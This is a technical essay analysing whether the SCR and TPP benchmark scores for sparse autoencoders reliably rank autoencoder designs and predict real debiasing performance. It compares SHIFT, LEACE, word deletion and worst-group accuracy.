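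Karvonen and colleagues consider two explanations for why some autoencoders score worse with larger dictionaries. One is feature splitting, which gets worse as dictionaries grow, though Matryoshka autoencoders would largely avoid it. The other is that the evaluator intervenes on a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Twenty latents are 0.12 percent of a dictionary of 16,384, but only 0.03 percent of one four times as large. The researchers doubt that the second explanation is sufficient, because designs without nested dictionaries still got worse from 16,000 to 65,000 latents in tests with *N* from 5 to 500.

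That test does not control for the share of latents ablated, because it compares the two sizes at the same *N* each time. To equalise the share, an evaluator would have to ablate four times as many latents in the larger dictionary. Chanin's scores for the two Gemma Scope autoencoders allow a rough version of this comparison:

| *N*, 16,000 latents | SCR | *N*, 65,000 latents | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
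| 2 | 0.132 | 10 | 0.174 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 20 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 50 | 0.349 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 100 | 0.364 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 500 | 0.351 |

The larger autoencoder does at least as well as the smaller one in every row when its *N* is four times the smaller one's in the second row and five times in the others. But with 20 latents ablated in both, the larger one scores 0.100 lower.

The comparison supports the second explanation but does not rule out splitting. If a concept occupies four times as many latents in the larger dictionary, ablating four times as many should restore the score. In that case, the two explanations are almost the same. The remaining question is whether the larger autoencoder also separates concepts less well when the evaluator ablates the number of latents that works best for it.

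In Chanin's tests, the smaller autoencoder's best score is 0.410, with 50 latents ablated, and the larger one's is 0.364, with 100. This difference of 0.046 is a little under half the difference at *N* = 20, which suggests that about half of the apparent penalty for size in this pair comes from using the same *N* for both. Absorption could account for some of the rest. The estimate is rough because Chanin tested only seven values of *N* and the two autoencoders may have different L0.

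Karvonen and colleagues are also inconsistent about the effect of size. They write in the text that Matryoshka is the only design whose separation of concepts improves with size, but in the caption to their chart of SCR at different *N* they write that ReLU autoencoders improve too. If the caption is right, SCR can rise with dictionary size without nested dictionaries. Training may also affect the size results, since every autoencoder was trained on the same 500 million tokens and the larger ones may have been further from fully trained.

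### From a higher rank to a better autoencoder

A researcher who concludes that Matryoshka autoencoders are better must assume that their lead exceeds the noise, that it comes from the design rather than the chosen *N*, and that a higher score means a better autoencoder.

Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30 to 40 percent, or about 0.09 on a typical SCR score. These margins are larger than evaluation noise and probably also larger than the variation from retraining. Gadgil and colleagues' results for Pythia-160M imply that SCR has a standard deviation of about 0.04 between trainings. If so, the difference between one autoencoder of each design would have a standard deviation of 0.057. Averaging over three sparsity levels would reduce this to 0.033, and the 0.09 lead would be nearly three times as large.

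Karvonen and colleagues mention SCR and absorption when they give these margins, but not TPP. A lead on TPP would need to be much larger in percentage terms. Gemma Scope's 65,000-latent autoencoder has a TPP score of 0.045 at *N* = 20. The threshold for separating two autoencoders with a single evaluation of each is a difference of 0.063, so a rival would need to score more than twice as high. A consistent lead across sparsity levels is better evidence, but it does not show how large the difference is.

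We can be less sure that the design caused the lead. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that ReLU autoencoders had less absorption than other designs. After they improved the training procedure, ReLU autoencoders had the most. They think the earlier result arose because many latents in the old autoencoders never fired. An autoencoder's rank can therefore depend on both its design and how well it was trained.

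Tuning may also have helped the Matryoshka autoencoders. Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench scores, including SCR, to choose between versions of the design:

- Giving the inner dictionaries less weight improved the language model's predictions but lowered SCR, so they kept equal weights.
- Preventing the larger dictionaries from influencing how the smaller ones learn also lowered SCR, and they dropped the idea.
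- Using three nested dictionaries instead of five improved predictions but lowered SCR and increased absorption.
- Choosing the dictionary sizes at random during training lowered SCR slightly, so they used fixed sizes.

A design selected partly for its SCR score has an advantage over baselines that weren't. The advantage is probably small compared with a lead of 0.09, since the last of these choices made only a minor difference. Differences that small may not be real. When Chanin retrained four similar Matryoshka variants, the training seed affected SCR far more than the choice of variant.

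The size of the lead also depends somewhat on *N*, although the designs rank in the same order from 5 to 50 latents. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found that a Matryoshka autoencoder needs about one latent to detect a word's first letter, while a BatchTopK autoencoder needs three. If gender is made up of 20 smaller concepts, such as pronouns and titles, and the same ratio applies, ablating 20 latents would cover all 20 concepts in the Matryoshka autoencoder but only about seven in the BatchTopK one. Ablating 60 would cover all of them in both. Whether this counts as better quality depends on the purpose, since needing fewer latents helps someone who has to read them but may not matter to someone who ablates them automatically.

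#### Evidence from other measures

Some of the best evidence that Matryoshka autoencoders separate concepts better comes from measures other than SCR and TPP. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka autoencoder and 0.49 for the BatchTopK one. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka autoencoders also score highest on RAVEL. Neither absorption rate nor RAVEL depends on a biased probe, as SCR does. Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered the known features best on the synthetic data described in the previous section.

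Bussmann and colleagues found a counterexample in a small model trained only on chess games, where researchers know the state of the board and can check whether the latents represent it. Matryoshka autoencoders did about as well as ReLU, P-annealing, gated and TopK autoencoders up to an L0 of 150, and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues give this result less weight because the model is so unlike a large language model. The position of a piece may also involve fewer general and specific versions of the same concept than ordinary text does, which would leave Matryoshka autoencoders less to improve.

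SCR therefore adds fairly little to the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, which would be strong without it. Evidence from SCR would be more valuable for choosing between gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, but the differences among them are too small for it to help much.

### Four autoencoders in the audit

Chanin's four long training runs provide a separate comparison of BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents. The ratio of spread to checkpoint jitter was 3.5 to 3.9 for SCR with up to 20 latents ablated. It was 14.2 for squared reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 4.2 for SAEBench's original sparse-probing test with one latent. TPP's ratio reached 3.0 to 3.9 only at *N* = 50 and 100, where its score falls as training proceeds.

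At small *N*, SCR can distinguish these four autoencoders about as well as ordinary sparse probing can. But the ratio does not show that SCR distinguishes their designs, because it includes every difference between the autoencoders, and two of them have twice the L0 of the other two. A score that responded only to L0 could also get a high ratio.

The difference between the designs also depends on when training stops. At an L0 of 50 with ten latents ablated, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for the BatchTopK autoencoder and rose by 0.005 for the Matryoshka one. If these trends were steady, training to 1.5 billion tokens, rather than stopping at 500 million as SAEBench did, would shift the difference by 0.07 in Matryoshka's favour, which is most of the lead that SAEBench reports.

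This pattern may count in SCR's favour. If growing absorption causes the BatchTopK decline, nested dictionaries should prevent much of it. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, so his results can't confirm this explanation. Measuring absorption at the same checkpoints would test it directly.

Chanin also checked whether different metrics rank the four autoencoders in the same order. Across the 30 metrics whose spread was at least as large as their jitter, the average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was +0.44. With four autoencoders, a correlation of 0.4 can mean that the autoencoder ranked first on one metric is ranked third on another. Many of the 30 metrics are the same test at different settings, such as SCR at several values of *N*, so they are not independent.

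Among the four similar Matryoshka variants, the average correlation was only +0.08, which is almost no agreement. Researchers who test small changes to a design are usually comparing variants that are similar in this way, so they can't expect other metrics to confirm their SCR or TPP results.

Chanin's two training studies and his set of synthetic autoencoders include no gated, TopK or P-annealing autoencoders. The closest evidence for the gated design comes from the related JumpReLU autoencoders, so the audit can't show whether SAEBench ranks gated autoencoders correctly.

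### How later papers use the scores

Researchers have since used SCR and TPP to judge changes in how they train autoencoders. The number of training runs and the size of the reported effects vary widely.

#### Reweighting the nested dictionaries

In their study of feature hedging, Chanin and colleagues trained ten autoencoders at each setting, which is unusually thorough. They argue that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but worsens hedging, because the inner dictionaries are small. They tried to balance the two problems by giving the inner dictionaries less weight.

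A single multiplier sets the weights of the five dictionaries. At 0.75, each dictionary has three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, so the innermost has 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, of the weight of the outermost. A multiplier of 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder, and 0 gives an ordinary BatchTopK one.

TPP was highest at a multiplier of about 0.75, as Chanin and colleagues had hoped, and so was sparse-probing accuracy. SCR was better at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues write that TPP and SCR should measure the same thing and that they do not fully understand why the results differ.

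Evaluation noise is an unlikely explanation. With ten autoencoders at each setting and Gemma Scope's level of noise at *N* = 20, the smallest reliable difference would be about 0.008 for SCR and 0.015 for TPP, though variation between training runs would raise both figures.

Researchers would therefore choose different autoencoders depending on whether they used TPP or SCR. The SCR ranking is what we would expect if absorption did more harm than hedging. This is puzzling, because hedging can produce a latent that mixes gender with profession, and such a latent should lower the SCR score. Perhaps hedging affects other pairs of concepts more than the ones SCR tests.

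#### Whitening the activations

Sarawatula and Klindt kept the autoencoder's design and whitened the data, transforming the model's activation vectors so that their entries are uncorrelated and vary equally. In their summary of results, they report gains of 54 percent on SCR and 372 percent on TPP.

Both figures apply only to ReLU autoencoders. With 20 latents ablated, whitening raised their average SCR from 0.176 to 0.271 and their average TPP from 0.021 to 0.098. For TopK autoencoders, SCR fell from 0.311 to 0.304 and TPP rose from 0.141 to 0.152, but neither change was statistically significant. The 372 percent increase in TPP is large mostly because the starting score was very low, and the actual gain is about 8 percentage points of accuracy.

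The ReLU gains of 0.095 on SCR and 0.078 on TPP are too large to be evaluation noise. They are averages over 12 pairs of autoencoders, covering two language models, two dictionary sizes and three sparsity penalties, and each autoencoder was apparently trained only once. Averaging reduces the smallest reliable difference to about 0.007 for SCR and 0.014 for TPP.

A change in sparsity could still account for part of these gains. The same penalty may produce a different L0 after whitening, and TPP in particular depends on L0. TopK autoencoders, whose L0 is fixed by construction, did not improve. But whitening slightly worsened the ReLU autoencoders' reconstructions, whereas a higher L0 would normally improve them.

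Whitening closed about 70 percent of the SCR difference between ReLU and TopK autoencoders without changing the ReLU design. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that some of the differences between designs may come from how easy each design is to train. If so, ReLU's last place in SAEBench's ranking is partly due to the usual training procedure.

#### Finetuning on the model's predictions

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested a short final stage of training, covering the last 25 million tokens, that also rewards an autoencoder for preserving the language model's predictions. This stage removed 20 to 50 percent of the loss in prediction quality caused by replacing the model's activations with reconstructions.

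In SAEBench, sparse probing and RAVEL scores improved substantially on ReLU autoencoders with 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, but SCR scores fell. Karvonen interprets this as a possible trade-off between goals. For one pair of autoencoders evaluated once each at *N* = 20, the fall would have to exceed about 0.03 to rule out evaluation noise.

If the fall is real, it may be partly because SCR doesn't measure what the new training stage improves. That stage trains the autoencoder to produce reconstructions that work well in the model's later layers. RAVEL runs those layers, but SCR applies its probe at the autoencoder's own layer. This explanation is incomplete, because sparse probing scores improved even though sparse probing doesn't run the later layers either.

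#### Citing the ranking

Other researchers cite the ranking as a reason to start from the Matryoshka design. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says these autoencoders are best or nearly best on SCR and on targeted concept removal, and that they remain stable or improve as the dictionary grows. Its summary mentions Gemma-2-2B but not the range of L0. SAEBench's results give much less reason to expect an advantage for an autoencoder with an L0 of 300, or for one trained on a model as small as Pythia-160M.

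## Whether a higher score means better debiasing

SCR grew out of a method for removing bias from classifiers. When Karvonen and colleagues introduced the score in 2024, they wrote that they were only trying to turn a concept-erasure task into a measure of progress, not to improve on the best erasure methods. Gadgil and colleagues go further and present SCR as a practical "use case" for their combined autoencoders, which suggests that they read a high score as a sign that an autoencoder is good at removing bias.

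An autoencoder helps someone with a biased classifier only if it raises accuracy on groups the classifier does poorly on, such as male nurses. It also has to work better than simpler methods, and it shouldn't need labels that would be enough to debias the classifier without the latents. Most of the evidence on these points concerns latent ablation in general, because few researchers have compared the scores with practical results.

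### The original experiment and its baselines

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT, with and without retraining, with several other methods. The table gives accuracy on profession in percent, both as an average over the balanced set and for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession:

| Method | Pythia-70M, average | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-2B, average | Gemma-2-2B, worst group |
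|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased probe | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Oracle probe | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

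SHIFT with retraining almost matches the oracle on both models, even for the worst group. Its strongest competitor is concept bottleneck probing, which represents each text by its similarity to a list of concept vectors and trains a classifier on those similarities. For the worst group, it scores 21 points below retrained SHIFT on Pythia-70M but only 6 points below on Gemma-2-2B.

SCR corresponds to SHIFT without retraining, which on the SCR scale scores 0.86 on Pythia-70M but only (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7), or 0.30, on Gemma-2-2B. After retraining, both reach 1.00. Retraining a linear probe is quick and needs no new data, so a practitioner would normally do it. The 0.30 therefore understates how useful the Gemma-2-2B latents are for debiasing.

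Before retraining, the Gemma-2-2B probe's accuracy on gender was 51.5 percent, close to chance, so the ablation had removed nearly all of gender's influence. The probe was right about 77.5 percent of the biographies in which gender and profession agree and 74.5 percent of those in which they conflict, so its mistakes had little to do with gender. A misplaced cut-off may have caused them by making the probe favour one profession for both men and women, and retraining would correct that.

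Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M to test whether a better autoencoder would help. Ablating latents in the sixteen or so ReLU autoencoders of the original set-up raised accuracy on profession from 59 to 88 percent. Ablating latents in a single TopK autoencoder at layer 4 raised it to 90 percent, while doing so in ReLU autoencoders at a similar position, the outputs of layers 3 and 4, raised it to only 79 percent.

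This is the best evidence that a design with higher SCR scores also does better in SHIFT's own setting. However, SCR is a rescaling of accuracy after ablation, so the result can't show that the score predicts anything beyond that accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy or accuracy after retraining.

### Deleting the gendered words

In 2025, an online critique of SHIFT showed that much simpler methods can solve the same task. Ten of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues ablated on Pythia-70M belong to the autoencoder at the model's embedding. These ten can respond only to particular tokens, because a token's vector at the embedding does not yet depend on the words around it. Ablating them alone gave 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 88.5 percent for all 55, so something close to a list of words provided most of the benefit.

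The critic then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a probe on the rest of the biased data, without using the autoencoder. This probe was 93.7 percent accurate on average and 89.2 percent accurate for the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining.

The comparison somewhat favors word deletion, because this probe used layer 1 of Pythia-70M and SHIFT's probe used layer 4. At layer 4, deleting the words gave 86.5 percent, more than 6 points below retrained SHIFT. Probes on either layer would probably look almost perfect on the biased data, so a practitioner could not tell that layer 1 was the better choice without balanced data or some other reason to trust early layers.

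Even so, the task is clearly easy. Telling professors from nurses seems to require little more than checking which words a biography contains. On another language model, the critic deleted the gendered words, trained a probe directly on the embeddings, and got 92.7 percent. An oracle probe trained on the full text of unbiased data got 89 percent, though another random seed might change which probe scores higher.

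One commenter agreed that a simpler method with the same information can match SHIFT on this task. The commenter worried that SHIFT might work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words. If so, it might also fail on tasks where deletion fails. The commenter proposed comparing the two methods on other data, perhaps the Amazon reviews, and pointed out that SHIFT, unlike deletion, can reveal a cue that nobody knew about beforehand.

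The commenter saw very weak evidence that SHIFT works more generally, based on experiments without embedding latents. The Gemma-2-2B experiment is one of these, because Gemma Scope has no autoencoder for the embedding. Retrained SHIFT nearly matched the oracle in that experiment. But latents in a model's early layers can also respond mainly to single words, so this result doesn't rule out the commenter's worry.

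Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced SHIFT's gradient calculations with sparse linear regression on stored activations to identify the latents that matter. They report comparable performance with much less computation. They also used Bias in Bios, so their results don't address the word-deletion critique.

The critique also applies to SCR, since half of its pairs come from the same dataset and have the same cue. When SCR measures the removal of gender, an autoencoder can score well by having clean latents for "he" and "she", which a practitioner could replace with a list of words. On Gemma-2-2B, the headline score probably measures the removal of profession, which isn't a debiasing task. Sentiment in product reviews is harder to reduce to a few words, so word deletion would be a more informative baseline on the Amazon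 pairs.

### What an average over four groups hides

Research on spurious cues usually reports worst-group accuracy, because a biased classifier fails mainly on the combinations that contradict the cue. SCR uses the average over all four combinations. If that average is $A$ and the groups are equally large, the worst group's accuracy $A_{\mathrm{worst}}$ satisfies

$$\max(0,\; 4A - 3) \;\le\; A_{\mathrm{worst}} \;\le\; A$$

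Worst-group accuracy reaches its lower limit of $4A - 3$, where $A$ is the average accuracy, when the classifier is perfect on the other three groups. An average of 84 percent is therefore compatible with a worst-group accuracy between 36 and 84 percent. If the average is 75 percent or less, the classifier could be wrong about every member of one group. For the Pythia-70M probe in the SHIFT experiment, an average of 75 percent corresponds to an SCR of 0.42, and many published scores are lower.

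The embedding experiment in the critique shows that these differences occur in practice. All four sets of latents below come from the same Pythia-70M autoencoders:

| Latents ablated | Average accuracy | Rescaled as SCR | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 0.86 | 76.0 |
| The 10 at the embedding | 85.6 | 0.76 | 72.3 |
| The other 45 | 84 | 0.71 | 58.5 |
| 55 chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 0.86 | 62.9 |

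Ablating the 45 latents outside the embedding gives almost the same SCR as ablating the ten at the embedding (0.71 compared with 0.76), but the worst group does 14 points worse. Ablating the 55 latents chosen with gender labels gives a result 0.10 higher on the SCR scale than ablating the ten embedding latents, but the worst group does 9 points worse. SCR also uses cue labels to choose latents, so the row for these 55 latents is the closest of the four to the benchmark's method.

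A user who cared about male nurses would therefore sometimes choose wrongly by following SCR. The table covers only different choices of latents, so it can't show how often this would happen when comparing different autoencoders.

### What other debiasing methods need to know

Researchers already have several ways to remove a known spurious cue. One is group-balanced retraining, often called deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits only the trained network's last layer on data in which every group is equally large. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that this relies on the assumption that the network has learned the intended features as well as the cue, and that the last layer merely gives the cue too much weight.

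Group-robust training, or Group DRO, trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), it requires group labels for all the data and resource-intensive retraining.

Linear concept erasure changes the activation vectors and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes the best-known version, LEACE, which changes the vectors as little as possible while making their covariance with the cue zero. Zero covariance prevents any linear classifier from predicting the cue.

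For a cue with two values, such as gender in this dataset, LEACE removes a single direction. Let $W$ be the matrix that whitens the activations, and let $u$ be the direction from the average man's biography to the average woman's after whitening, scaled to length 1. If $x$ is an activation vector measured from the overall mean, LEACE replaces it with

$$r(x) = x - W^{-1}u\,(u \cdot Wx)$$

Ablating latents also subtracts directions from $x$, but the amount subtracted depends on how strongly each latent fires and is zero when the latent is off. LEACE changes almost every vector at least slightly.

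The methods differ in the labels they need:

| Method | What it changes | Cue labels needed? | Task labels needed on texts where cue and label disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Ablates latents that a person judges irrelevant | No | No |
| SCR | Ablates the latents most closely tied to the cue | Yes | Only to calculate the score |
| LEACE | Removes the cue's direction from the activations | Yes | No |
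| Group-balanced retraining | Refits the last layer | Yes | Yes |
| Group-robust training | Trains the whole network | Yes, for all training data | Yes |

SCR's oracle probe is essentially what group-balanced retraining produces, so such retraining would score about 1 by construction. Anyone with enough labelled texts to calculate SCR could use the oracle probe instead of ablating latents.

LEACE is a fairer baseline because it needs the same labels that SCR uses to choose latents. An evaluator could apply LEACE to the activations, pass the result to the same biased probe and calculate an SCR score from the probe's accuracy. An autoencoder that scored below LEACE would have added nothing to the debiasing already possible with the cue labels alone.

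LEACE might not be a very strong baseline without retraining, because it does not use the intended label. Holsteg and colleagues warn that erasing gender can also worsen predictions of profession, since some professions are strongly associated with gender.

LEACE also can't replace SHIFT when cue and label always agree. The gender labels are then the same as the profession labels, so erasing gender also erases all linear information about profession. Holsteg and colleagues' refinement, SPLICE, preserves the activations' covariance with the intended label, but it fails here too because it would have to remove and preserve the same direction. SHIFT's advantage, which SCR doesn't test, is that a person can tell a latent for "she" from a latent for hospitals without any labels.

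### Results on other datasets

For comparison with latent ablation, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, provide recent figures for the established methods on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. A classifier has to detect toxic comments without relying on mentions of demographic groups. The researchers defined the groups for retraining automatically, using text patterns that a language model proposed. These are worst-group accuracies in percent over 16 combinations of label and identity:

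| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| LEACE | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Group-balanced retraining | 71.8 | 72.1 |

On BERT, group-balanced retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points while lowering average accuracy from 92.6 to 91.0 percent. Someone who looked only at the average would have rejected the most effective method. SCR has less of this problem because its balanced set weights rare and common combinations equally.

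Some established methods, such as Just Train Twice, don't need cue labels for training either. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary classifier, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the classifier got wrong. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists its worst-group accuracy as 86.7 percent on Waterbirds, where the cue is the background of a bird photograph, and 81.1 percent on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The figures for an untreated classifier are 72.6 and 47.2 percent. Such methods need some training examples that contradict the cue, but SHIFT's biased set has none.

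#### Ablating latents in image models

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested latent ablation on the same two image datasets. CLIP matches images with text, so it can classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class. The researchers used cue labels to find latents that fire more strongly when the cue is present, and chose how many to ablate by measuring accuracy on separate validation images.

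They used two rules for that decision. The strict rule maximised both overall and worst-group accuracy, while the relaxed rule favoured the worst group and allowed accuracy on the others to fall by up to 4 percent. Worst-group accuracies in percent at the best layer were:

| Dataset | Untreated | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 22.4 | 24.6 | 36.6 |
| CelebA | 77.8 | 81.1 | 86.7 |

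On CelebA, the published percentages are consistent with a test set of four groups with 180 images each. If the test set was that size, the gain under the strict rule is six images at the best of the twelve layers. The usual CelebA task was also reversed, so CLIP had to identify gender, and hair colour was the spurious cue.

CLIP received no training on either task and started from a much lower accuracy on Waterbirds, so these results are not directly comparable with those for Just Train Twice. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), a closer comparison, splits CLIP's embeddings into concepts without an autoencoder and reports that removing background concepts improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6 percent. Whether that figure is in percentage points or relative, it is well above the 2.2 points (a 10 percent relative gain) that latent ablation achieved under the strict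 rule.

The CLIP results also allow a rough check of whether average and worst-group accuracy rank autoencoders in the same order. Joseph and colleagues report both accuracies after ablation at each of twelve layers. The classifier is the same each time, so SCR on a balanced test set would rank the layers by average accuracy. The rank correlation between average and worst-group accuracy is 0.75 on CelebA and 0.82 on Waterbirds. However, six of the twelve Waterbirds ablations changed neither accuracy, and the correlation among the other six is only 0.41.

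These correlations suggest that a score based on average accuracy is a useful but imperfect guide to worst-group accuracy. They are probably higher than they would be for SCR, because the strict rule selected ablations that improved both accuracies. They also come from autoencoders at different layers, while SAEBench mostly compares designs at the same layer.

#### When ablation damages the task

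In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss in performance when they removed gender from CLIP's embeddings of CelebA portraits. They measured bias with a KL divergence, which is zero when the images returned by a search have the same mix of men and women as the whole dataset. Ablating latents lowered the divergence from 0.114 to 0.061. But the worst group's ROC-AUC for recognising hair colour fell from 0.755 to 0.528, where 0.5 is chance.

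The choice of latents mattered here too. Ablating latents selected with a linear probe raised the divergence to 0.260, more than twice the untreated value, though results varied widely between runs. Projecting out a gender direction without any autoencoder gave a divergence of 0.071.

Unlike SCR, Bărbălau and colleagues' experiment doesn't add the reconstruction error back to the autoencoder's output, so some of the lost accuracy may come from poor reconstruction rather than from the ablation.

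The same autoencoder gave a better result when its encoder weights were used to define a gender direction, which was then projected out. With an adjustment to protect accuracy on hair colour, the divergence was 0.079 and the worst group's ROC-AUC was 0.752, almost the same as before debiasing. An autoencoder can therefore be useful for debiasing even if ablating its latents works badly, which a score based only on ablation would not show.

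### Evidence from other tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues came close to testing SHIFT without cue labels. They trained probes that each used eight latents, then tested them on data that differed from the training data, for example in French instead of English. One language model described the latents, and another ranked them by relevance to the task, placing those that looked spurious lower. The researchers then removed the lowest-ranked latents.

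Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the ROC-AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. For a third task, the paper reports an increase of 0.077 but explains it as though removing latents had made the probe worse. Even the clear gains were much smaller than the accuracy lost when the data changed, so Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that spurious latents were not the main problem.

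The main problem was that relevant latents often failed on the new data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English text, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but its ROC-AUC was only 0.64 in French text. SCR cannot detect this kind of failure because its training and test texts come from the same datasets. An autoencoder might remove gender cleanly from short English biographies but leave much of it in other kinds of text.

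Their results also bear on whether latents can reveal unknown spurious cues. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent for punctuation led the researchers to notice a real spurious cue, which was that the AI text ended with a full stop more often. They later found that they could have discovered this without an autoencoder, by checking which tokens in a large body of text most activated an ordinary probe.

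Google DeepMind researchers reported similarly disappointing results in 2025 and gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. According to Bărbălau and colleagues, the autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar data. But this result concerns detection, and an autoencoder that detects a concept poorly in new data might still help to remove it from familiar data.

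Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, studied removal with a score much like TPP. The score is the accuracy lost on the targeted concept minus the average accuracy lost on other concepts. Latents did better than the language model's own neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons when they set the chosen units to zero, but in 38 of 40 when they reduced each activation according to how typical it was of the targeted concept.

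In the SHIFT experiment, by contrast, ablating latents worked far better than ablating neurons. The advantage of latents therefore seems to depend on the task and on how much of each activation the researcher removes. TPP always removes all of it, so a low TPP score doesn't show that an autoencoder would work poorly for interventions that remove only part.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) ablated concepts during finetuning, before a model had learned to rely on them. The researcher who wrote the word-deletion critique called the results of this and other follow-ups to SHIFT promising, but considered their settings still fairly artificial. Even a clear success would not validate SCR unless autoencoders with higher SCR scores also worked better for this purpose.

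### The missing direct test

No study appears to have measured SCR or TPP alongside worst-group accuracy on the same autoencoders. Such a study would directly test whether a higher score means better debiasing. Part of it would take almost no extra computation, because SAEBench already runs the biased probe on a balanced set for every autoencoder and could report accuracy for each of the four groups from the same predictions.

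A fuller test would run SHIFT on autoencoders with a wide range of scores, as a practitioner would. A person or a language model would choose the latents without cue labels, and the researchers would then retrain the probe on the biased data and measure worst-group accuracy. If autoencoders with higher SCR or TPP scores consistently led to higher accuracy, the scores would be useful for choosing between them. Word deletion and concept bottleneck probing should serve as baselines, since neither requires cue labels or an autoencoder.

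The choice of task matters as much as the choice of autoencoders. On the task of telling professors from nurses, retrained SHIFT already matches the oracle so closely that better latents could hardly improve it. A useful task would have a cue that doesn't depend on a short list of words, and its test set would need enough examples in every group to detect differences of a few points.
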